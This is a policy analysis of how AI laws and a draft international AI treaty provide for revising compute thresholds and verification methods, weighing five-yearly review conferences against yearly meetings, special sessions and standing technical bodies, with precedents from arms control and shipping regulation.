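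Researchers disagree about whether even the durable methods could enforce a fixed limit for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking new chips would fundamentally fail. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed level of computation or capability, because chips become more numerous and powerful while algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues' view looks more realistic for the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis excludes consumer graphics processors and legal and commercial obstacles, which would matter a great deal if a violation needed only a dozen chips.

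Baker and colleagues would therefore use verification mainly to oversee the newest and largest systems, so that governments can understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. States that needed more time could also slow the drift by restricting chip manufacturing or compute-intensive experiments with algorithms, though at considerable cost.

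## How AI rules and draft AI agreements provide for their own revision

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, so anyone who sets one also has to decide who may change it. The European Union gives that power to the European Commission, while California leaves it to the legislature and requires a yearly review. A draft treaty by researchers would let a technical body change the treaty's limits within a day.

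### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. It also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

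The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the text and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Either body can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Blocking requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government has a veto. The Commission's powers last five years and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke them at any time.

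The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP in the guidelines it published in July 2025. It can also deal with an outdated threshold one model at a time, by designating a model below it that has equivalent capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The guidelines added a second number, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can revise that number without asking the Parliament or the governments, but its guidelines do not bind the courts.

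These provisions concern which models the rules cover. The closest equivalent for checking compliance is Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission sets the details in an implementing act, a lower-level regulation that a committee of member governments votes on. It can therefore change how evaluations work without amending the Act. A new right, such as a power to count the chips in a data centre, would need new legislation.

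The Act also schedules reviews. In the 2024 text, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It must report on supervision and governance by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, then repeat both reports every four years. After a report, the Commission can only make a proposal, which the Parliament and the Council would have to pass. The first full review is due five years after the Act took effect, which is about the usual gap between arms control review conferences. The Commission can change the threshold without waiting for that review.

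### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. It must also prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders could usually verify a revenue figure more easily than a count of operations, which may appear only in the developer's own records.

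The department reports to the Legislature, and only the Legislature can change the definitions. An ordinary California bill takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made in January 2027 and enacted that autumn would apply from January 2028. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the yearly review has no record to judge yet.

### The Council of Europe's conference of parties

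The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention has no compute threshold and no inspectors. Each party reports on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

The parties are to "consult periodically" in a Conference of the Parties, where they may recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. The conference does not meet at fixed intervals. The organisation's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, or a majority of the parties asks for it.

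The conference gives an opinion on a proposed amendment to the convention but cannot adopt it. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the amendment, which takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it. A single party can therefore delay an amendment indefinitely by not accepting it. No state appears to have proposed one.

### A draft treaty with a technical body

Unlike these rules, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would send foreign inspectors into data centres. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

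The treaty would have two organs. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate verification. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term and could dismiss him or her.

#### What the technical body could change

| Limit or method | In the draft | Who can change it | Covered by the emergency power |
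|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs | 10^24 FLOP | Technical body | Yes |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 FLOP | Technical body | Yes |
| Runs that need approval | 10^22 FLOP | Technical body | Yes |
| Largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites | Equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Technical body | Yes |
| Boundary of restricted research | Described in categories | Technical body | Yes |
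| Approved training techniques | A list kept by the technical body | Technical body | Not mentioned |
| Methods of checking what chips are doing | Inspectors, cameras, power readings and others | Technical body | Not mentioned |
| Challenge inspections in one country | 20 a year | Executive Council | No |
| Yearly production of AI chips | No cap set | Executive Council | No |

The Director-General can use the emergency power to put a time-sensitive change into effect immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". After thirty days, the change needs the Council's approval to continue, so either the United States or China could end it.

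The emergency list does not include verification methods. If inspectors discovered that a developer could fool their power meters, the Director-General could lower a threshold that day but could not use this clause to introduce a different measuring device. The chips might have to stay switched off until a new method was in place. The technical body would lead research into better methods.

The draft is less clear about when changes made under the ordinary procedure take effect. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that they need the Council's agreement first. Under Article XIV it "may change" definitions and methods subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands until a member objects. The drafters' commentary supports the second reading, since it describes rapid decisions subject to a possible veto. But the draft sets no deadline for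 the veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes does have deadlines, and a real agreement would probably need them too, because without them a developer would not know whether a new limit was final.

Article XIII lets the technical body test models that developers have trained within the rules, to learn what a given amount of computation can now produce and when a limit needs changing. The commentary adds that the body should watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, since better prompting can improve a model's performance without further training.

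#### Limits that have to move together

Changing one of these numbers can upset another. The drafters calculate how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach each threshold, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' usual speed, and half of the peak rate. The group would then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second:

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

At that speed, an owner of 16 unmonitored chips could break the rule on approval within about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.

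Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, and the technical body cuts both thresholds to a third to compensate. The same chips would then reach the lower threshold in 2.4 days and the upper one in eight months. To restore the original times, the body would also have to cut the permitted group from 16 chips to about five.

Lowering the limit would make inspectors' work harder. The drafters think that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They expect a limit of 16 to be challenging, and mention that it might have to fall to eight. The technical body could lower the limit within a day, but national authorities would then have to find many more small groups of chips. When the treaty first takes effect, they would have 120 days to find the larger groups and move them to declared sites. The draft does not specify a new period for chips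 that a later change brings under the rules.

The technical body could also loosen limits by allowing larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, again subject to veto. A government that wanted the rules to stay strict would therefore have to watch these exceptions as well as the thresholds.

#### What the Council would keep

Changes to the purpose of an article or to the way the treaty is governed would count as amendments. The Council would propose them, send them to all the parties with an explanation and adopt them by consensus. The draft does not require the other parties to vote or ratify, so the two governments initially on the Council could amend the treaty for everyone. The other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

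The drafters argue that the treaty can respond faster if fewer parties have to agree to a change, and that requiring consensus in the Council protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But China or the United States could also use its veto to stop the technical body from tightening a limit, even if every other party wanted it tightened. The Council may admit more members over time, and each new member would also have a veto.

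Under the draft treaty, a review conference would meet three years after the treaty took effect and every three years after that. The draft copies the conference's task almost word for word from the NPT. All parties would be invited, but the conference would have no stated power to make decisions. The drafters chose three years because AI has tended to change rapidly, and they suggest that even this may be too long. They support such conferences by saying that review conferences have adapted the NPT. This gives the conferences too much credit, because the IAEA's Board approved most of the important changes to safeguards. The draft itself gives the technical work to a standing body rather than to the conference.

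#### Objecting and leaving

A country outside the Council would have little chance of stopping a change it disliked. Its best hope would be to persuade the United States or China to veto the change. It could also raise a concern about how another party was applying the treaty. That party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to respond, and the Council would rule on the matter if the response did not settle it. This process may help in a dispute between two parties outside the Council, but not in a dispute with the Council.

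A country would have to give twelve months' notice to leave the agreement, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. A government that joined while the limit was 16 chips could therefore find the limit reduced to five and be unable to refuse without serious consequences.

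Parliaments might hesitate to accept these terms. The drafters acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty today and that many of the numbers in their draft are guesses. They suggest that a real treaty might leave such details to separate agreements, as the NPT does with safeguards. One alternative they mention is the approach taken in space law, where governments have never amended the Outer Space Treaty but have negotiated new treaties as problems arose.

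### The provisions compared

| Provision | Who decides | How often | Who can stop a change | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Commission | When necessary | Parliament or Council of the EU | Apparently not |
| California's definitions | Legislature | Yearly recommendations | Legislature, by not acting, or the governor | First report due by January 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Committee of Ministers, then every party | No fixed interval | Any party | Apparently not |
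| MIRI draft: technical limits and methods | Technical body | At any time | Any Executive Council member | Draft only |
| MIRI draft: amendments | Executive Council | At any time | Any Executive Council member | Draft only |

Of the laws and proposals in the table, only California's law requires a yearly review of the compute threshold, though the reviewer cannot change it. The Commission and MIRI's technical body could change their thresholds, but have no deadline for considering a change.

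### Two decisions about timing

#### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also had to decide how often to update their shared account of the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report, which some thirty governments support, surveys research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred independent experts contribute. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

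In October 2025 the writers began to publish shorter "key updates" between editions. They said the field moves too quickly for one publication a year to keep up, since important changes can happen within months or even weeks. The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, published in November, covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risks.

The report could be updated without a treaty amendment or a conference because it is not binding. A government may learn from an update that a rule is out of date, but the update does not change any threshold or inspection method.

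#### The 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

The other example is the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva in November 2026. The parties had set its dates, 16 to 20 November, at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 13 No. 5*. The chair told the preparatory committee, according to the UN's automatic transcript, that the parties had endorsed the Swiss ambassador as president in June 2026 by a silence procedure, under which a nomination passes if nobody objects in writing.

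The main subject was lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. The parties created an expert group on them at their fifth review conference, in 2016. UNODA's *Final report* (2025) records the parties' 2023 decision to continue the group's work. The group adopted its last report under that mandate by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told the preparatory committee, according to another UN transcript. It had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

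Campaigners wanted the review conference to move straight to negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, and blamed years of stalemate largely on states using the consensus rule to block progress. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

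The conference agreed to two more years of work instead. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

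The president and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called this a significant achievement. The group may now draft the instrument itself, which goes further than its earlier task of agreeing on elements. But when the two years end in 2028, twelve years after the parties created the group, the parties will still have to decide whether to adopt its draft. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention.

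The decision does not revise a verification method either. The convention has no inspectorate whose methods the conference could have updated. Thöni, the conference president, told reporters the talks would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

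## Would a five-year cycle suit AI verification? The argument step by step

The argument against leaving AI verification to a five-yearly review conference has four premises:

1. AI verification depends on technical facts that can change within months.
2. If only a review conference may revise the methods, they stay fixed for years.
3. Failed conferences lengthen the delay.
4. Outdated methods miss violations or burden parties that comply.

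If all four are true, states should be able to revise verification methods between review conferences as well as at them. The conferences could still do other work.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI researchers, lets a technical body change methods between conferences, so they evidently accept much of the argument. Steps with no named author are this report's own analysis, and no AI agreement has yet tested them.

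### How fast do the facts change?

Hardware gives one reason to doubt the first premise. Few factories make advanced chips, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and owners keep expensive chips for years. Even the threat from training spread over many sites may develop slowly. Ansari writes that if such training keeps scaling, the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. A conference held every five years would meet twice in that time.

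But an agreement that relied only on slow-changing facts could do little more than count chips. Inspectors would not know what the chips were doing, or whether a compute threshold still matched the danger. Such details can need attention soon after they are written. The MIRI draft appeared in November 2025, and six months later *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), whose author also works at MIRI, proposed amending its rule on registering groups of chips. *An International Agreement*, in its July 2026 version, calls the proposal technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concedes that new capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. One proposed correction to an untested draft is weak evidence of how often a working treaty would need revision, since negotiators would probably find the worst mistakes early.

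The first premise also claims more than the argument needs, which is only that at least one important method is likely to fail between two conferences. Suppose an agreement relies on seven methods, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails within five years is 1 − 0.9^35, or 97.5 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is only an assumption, but even at 2 per cent a year the chance is about half.

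### Would the methods really stay fixed?

Drafters can reduce the need for revision by wording rules functionally, so that they describe what something does instead of naming a particular product or technique. The MIRI draft measures groups of chips by their speed and memory, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit, so the rule would cover a chip nobody has designed yet. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters (the numbers the model learns), including reinforcement learning.

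Such wording keeps a rule's legal scope up to date, but inspectors still need a way to observe whatever the rule covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covered Novichok-type agents long before its Schedule 1 inspection duties did. The MIRI drafters also acknowledge that states would probably have to update the agreement if a new form of AI needed fewer specialised chips.

A second objection is that standing bodies already revise methods between conferences, as the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's Secretariat have done. This is true, but the premise concerns a treaty that lets only the conference revise methods, and the objection is a reason to avoid writing such a treaty. States can end up with one unintentionally. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still disagree about whether their annual meeting may take substantive decisions. An AI agreement would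 therefore have to specify which body can change which method.

A standing body can also fail to agree on how verification should work. The OPCW's Executive Council tried for years to agree on how states' proposals should affect which chemical plants are inspected, but did not succeed.

### How much do failed conferences matter?

A failed review conference does not necessarily stop work elsewhere. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, reports that the OPCW's annual conference moved ahead with funds for identifying the users of chemical weapons, while the review conference that followed ended without a final document. Recent review conferences failed because of disputes over Syria, Ukraine, Iran and the Middle East, which might not affect an AI agreement. If the agreement began with only the United States and China, fewer governments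 would have to agree.

The OPCW example depends on a second body having the authority to act, which the third premise assumes is missing. An AI agreement would also soon have disputes of its own. If one party accused another of hiding chips, the accused could withhold consent from the whole final document, including a paragraph on power meters. At the chemical conferences' past rate of agreement, the mean wait for a final document is 5.8 years, more than twice what it would be without failures. An AI conference might do better, but there is no record to base an estimate on.

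### Can safety margins and overlapping methods cover the gap?

States could set a limit well below the level they consider dangerous and let the margin absorb a few years of change. The MIRI draft does this. Its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is meant to leave "a buffer against algorithmic progress". If the limit is m times lower than the dangerous level, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts

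t = ln(m) / ln(r) years

A tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. To last five years at the threefold rate, the margin would have to be 243-fold. A limit that low would subject a great many harmless training runs to inspection. The states would miss fewer violations but would place a heavier burden on parties that comply. The draft also bans research into better algorithms, and margins would last longer if states could enforce that ban.

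Overlapping methods offer cheaper protection. Baker and colleagues combine checks on the chip, checks from outside the chip, and information from people who work for the developer. Suppose three independent methods each miss 30 per cent of violations. Together they miss 2.7 per cent, and if one becomes useless, the other two miss 9 per cent. Many governments could tolerate that until the next conference. However, one technical change can defeat several methods. If training moved to smaller sites, satellite searches and power readings would become less useful, and inspectors might have to rely on whistleblowers alone.

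Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. The parties would need to grant that access in advance. Otherwise they would have to negotiate extra visits just when their existing method had stopped working.

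On these figures, margins and overlap might protect an agreement for a year or two, which is long enough for a yearly meeting to act but too short for a conference held every five years. The fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form, and the argument's conclusion seems sound.

### The case for keeping review conferences

An agreement could give another body the power to revise methods and still benefit from a review conference, partly because the conference could help secure governments' consent. Inspectors in a data centre may learn trade secrets or see military work, and a government is more likely to cooperate if it helped make the rules. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first decide for everyone, and the review conference is the only meeting to which the text expressly invites every party. Attending is worth less if the conference cannot decide anything,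 so a real agreement would need to give it some powers.

Companies plan data centres years ahead, so they would also want predictable duties. A long interval between conferences is a poor way to provide them. In shipping, the committee that adopts the rules considers amendments at its ordinary meetings, and industry gets a fixed period of notice before a new rule applies. An AI agreement could do the same.

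A better argument for a five-year cycle is that its fixed dates force governments and inspectors to review how verification is working even without a crisis. The IAEA's Secretariat, for example, timed its "93+2" programme for the 1995 NPT conference. A standing body busy with individual problems might never ask whether its whole approach still works.

Finally, somebody has to check the inspectorate. The MIRI drafters defend careful review partly by arguing that overzealous actors could otherwise "impose misguided restrictions" on the public for little benefit. Inspectors may also be poor judges of their own methods. A conference of all the parties could ask how often they had raised false alarms, whether they had leaked confidential information, and whether they had inspected some countries more than others without good reason. In the MIRI draft, the effective check is the Executive Council's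 veto. To serve as a check, the conference would need an independent report on the inspectorate and perhaps the power to suspend a method.

None of these benefits depends on an interval of exactly five years. Five years would be tolerable if another body handled urgent changes, but the three-year interval in the MIRI draft seems more sensible for a field in which the leading chips change every two or three years.

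### Four ways to revise a method

Besides a conference every five years, an agreement could provide for a yearly meeting, special sessions on demand, or a standing body whose changes take effect unless enough parties object. The table compares these options on speed, consent, cost and the risk of capture, meaning that a body comes to serve the companies it oversees or one powerful member. The standing body is assumed to give 90 days' notice of a change, which a third of the parties can block.

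| Design | Typical wait | Consent | Risk of capture | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-yearly conference | 2.5 years, and longer after a failure | Every party, by custom | One state can trade its consent for other concessions | Low, as meetings are rare |
| Yearly meeting | Six months | Every party or a majority | Large delegations have more influence | Moderate |
| Special session | About a month after a request | Usually a majority | A large bloc can set the agenda | Irregular |
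| Standing body | 90 days | Silence counts as consent | Developers and the main funders have regular access | Highest, with permanent staff |

#### Special sessions

The figure for special sessions comes from the OPCW's vote on identifying the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists eleven states that asked for the session, including Britain, Japan and the United States. According to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018), the request was dated 29 May 2018, more than 64 countries had approved it by early June, and the states voted on 27 June, 29 days after the request.

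Moving that quickly meant proceeding without every party's consent. SIPRI notes that some parties did not support even holding the session. Kalamanov (2018), the head of the Russian delegation, expressed "categorical disagreement" with the result in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* and objected to what he saw as the politicisation of the organisation.

#### Changes that take effect unless states object

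The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has amended its main treaties by an objection procedure for about fifty years. Under MARPOL, its convention on pollution from ships, a committee adopts a change to a technical annex and sets a date for it to take effect. That date is at least 16 months after adoption, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping industry association. The change then applies to the parties unless a third of them, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. Most such changes cause little argument.

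The procedure met opposition when states tried to use it for the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay if their fuel caused too many emissions. In April 2025, 63 states voted for the plan and 16 against, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. Over the following months, the American government threatened tariffs and sanctions against states that supported it. At the October meeting called to adopt the plan, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, under which each government would have to approve the change. BIMCO thought this would have made the starting date uncertain and probably much later.

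The committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year without voting on that proposal. IMO (2025) announced that members would use the time to work towards consensus. BIMCO described three largely uncontroversial amendments in the same package as "hostage" to the dispute and expected a state to bring them back separately the following spring.

Delegations did not reach consensus during the year. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the regular committee took over the day reserved for the vote. By then, some delegations were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a weaker text that the committee approved as a basis for further talks, with measures starting in 2029 at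 the earliest.

The opponents won before the objection stage began, because a majority first had to adopt the plan. An objection procedure only speeds up the steps after adoption. It suits small technical changes, but a proposal with large economic effects gives opponents a reason to attack the procedure itself. A new compute threshold could affect billions of dollars of investment, so an AI body could expect similar attacks unless the treaty specified which changes it could make.

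#### Who can afford a standing body

Membership fees need not exclude small states. ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, sets its minimum contribution at about 67,000 Canadian dollars a year for 2026 to 2028. Under the MIRI draft, only Executive Council members would pay assessed contributions to the regular budget, which would spare small states the fee but make the technical body financially dependent on the United States and China. Expertise would probably cost small states more than fees. A government with no AI specialists could not easily judge a technical proposal in 90 days and would probably not respond, and the procedure would count its silence as consent.

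### Four test cases

No single design is best for every change an AI agreement might need. The table gives a judgment on each combination.

| Case | Five-yearly conference | Yearly meeting | Special session | Standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip breaks a monitoring tool | Too slow | Workable with extra visits | Excessive | Best |
| Training split across many sites | Useful for rethinking the approach | Best for new registration duties | Useful in an emergency | Best for linking records |
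| Shift to reinforcement learning | Too slow | Good for confirming a rule | Useful if the gap is large | Best for an interim rule |
| Request to inspect model weights | Good for preparing an amendment | Good for voluntary trials | Possible for one urgent case | Unsuitable for creating the right |

#### A new chip generation breaks a monitoring tool

Suppose inspectors detect AI training from variations in a chip's power use, and a new chip's different pattern makes their software unreliable. The parties' promises have not changed, so a standing body could approve new software after 90 days. Waiting for a yearly meeting, six months on average, would be bearable if inspectors could visit more often in the meantime. A special session would bring delegations from every capital just to approve a software update. By the time a five-yearly conference met, manufacturers might be selling chips two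 generations newer.

Building the new tool may take longer than approving it. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal on-chip security features, with less secure versions possible within months. A fast approval procedure helps little until there is a tool to approve, so the right to make extra visits could matter more than the choice of design.

States could shorten the gap by requiring manufacturers to give inspectors samples of new chips before they go on sale. Inspectors would then work closely with a few companies, and a manufacturer might promote a tool that worked well only on its own products. Independent laboratories could reduce that risk by repeating the tests.

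#### Training split across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Inspectors could ask that organisation for a single set of records covering all the sites. A standing body could introduce this procedure if the treaty already gave inspectors access to each site.

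Decentralised training has many contributors and no central coordinator, so inspectors may have nobody to ask. The parties might respond by requiring owners to register smaller groups of chips. Universities and small companies would then face inspection for the first time, and many governments would need new laws. An open decision at a yearly meeting is more appropriate for a change like that than approval by silence. If states had evidence of a dangerous run already under way, they could call a special session.

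Running a finished model raises a similar problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that several monitoring methods that rate well for a single cluster face structural difficulties when the work is spread over machines that inspectors cannot trust. If both kinds of dispersal became normal, new registration rules might not be enough, and the parties would have to ask whether they could still enforce limits on computation. A review conference is well suited to that question, and if Ansari's estimate of up to a decade is right, even one held every five years might take it up in time.

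#### A shift of computation to reinforcement learning

The MIRI draft's definition of training already includes reinforcement learning, but leaves room for dispute over whether to count the computation a model uses to produce its attempts at a task. Suppose a developer trains an existing model further, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP to produce attempts and another 6 × 10^22 to adjust the model. The total of 1.2 × 10^23 exceeds the draft's limit of 10^23 for this kind of training, but each part is under it.

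A standing body could issue a counting rule in 90 days. It would probably notice the problem early, because the draft requires developers to submit their code and an estimate of total computation before any run above 10^22 FLOP. But the rule would determine who had broken the treaty, and a government whose developer was suddenly over the limit would say the body had invented a new duty. The next yearly meeting could confirm or reject the rule, which would bring in wider consent without delaying it. States would need a special session only if developers were exploiting the gap on a large scale. A five-yearly conference could easily miss the shift, since reasoning models came to dominate the frontier within about a year.

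Delay can also hurt developers. Under the MIRI draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a compliant developer with a new method of reinforcement learning would have to wait for permission. If the list were revised slowly, such developers would have a strong reason to press the technical body for quick approvals. Whether new techniques are allowed or forbidden by default therefore affects both whom a delay harms and who will try to capture the body.

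#### A request to inspect model weights

A model's weights hold most of what it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so few governments would gladly hand them to foreign inspectors. The MIRI draft addresses this in advance. It requires parties to give the technical body, on request, saved copies of a model from a monitored run. The body's officials test models at its own facilities or at monitored sites, and other parties get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees.

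If a treaty contains such a right, a standing body can settle the details, such as how inspectors store a copy and when they delete it. If it doesn't, the body should not create the right just because no government objected. A government that missed a 90-day deadline to object would hardly feel it had agreed to hand over its most valuable model, and could refuse. A special session might call for one urgent inspection, but a state that lost the vote could react as Russia did in 2018.

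A general right to inspect weights needs an amendment that each affected government has accepted. The slow pace of a review conference does the least harm here, because governments would want years of evidence that inspectors can keep a model secret. A yearly meeting could organise voluntary trials, and the conference could examine the results and discuss terms. Until an amendment took effect, inspectors could test models on the owner's premises without receiving a copy, but they would have to make sure the owner had not substituted a more harmless model.
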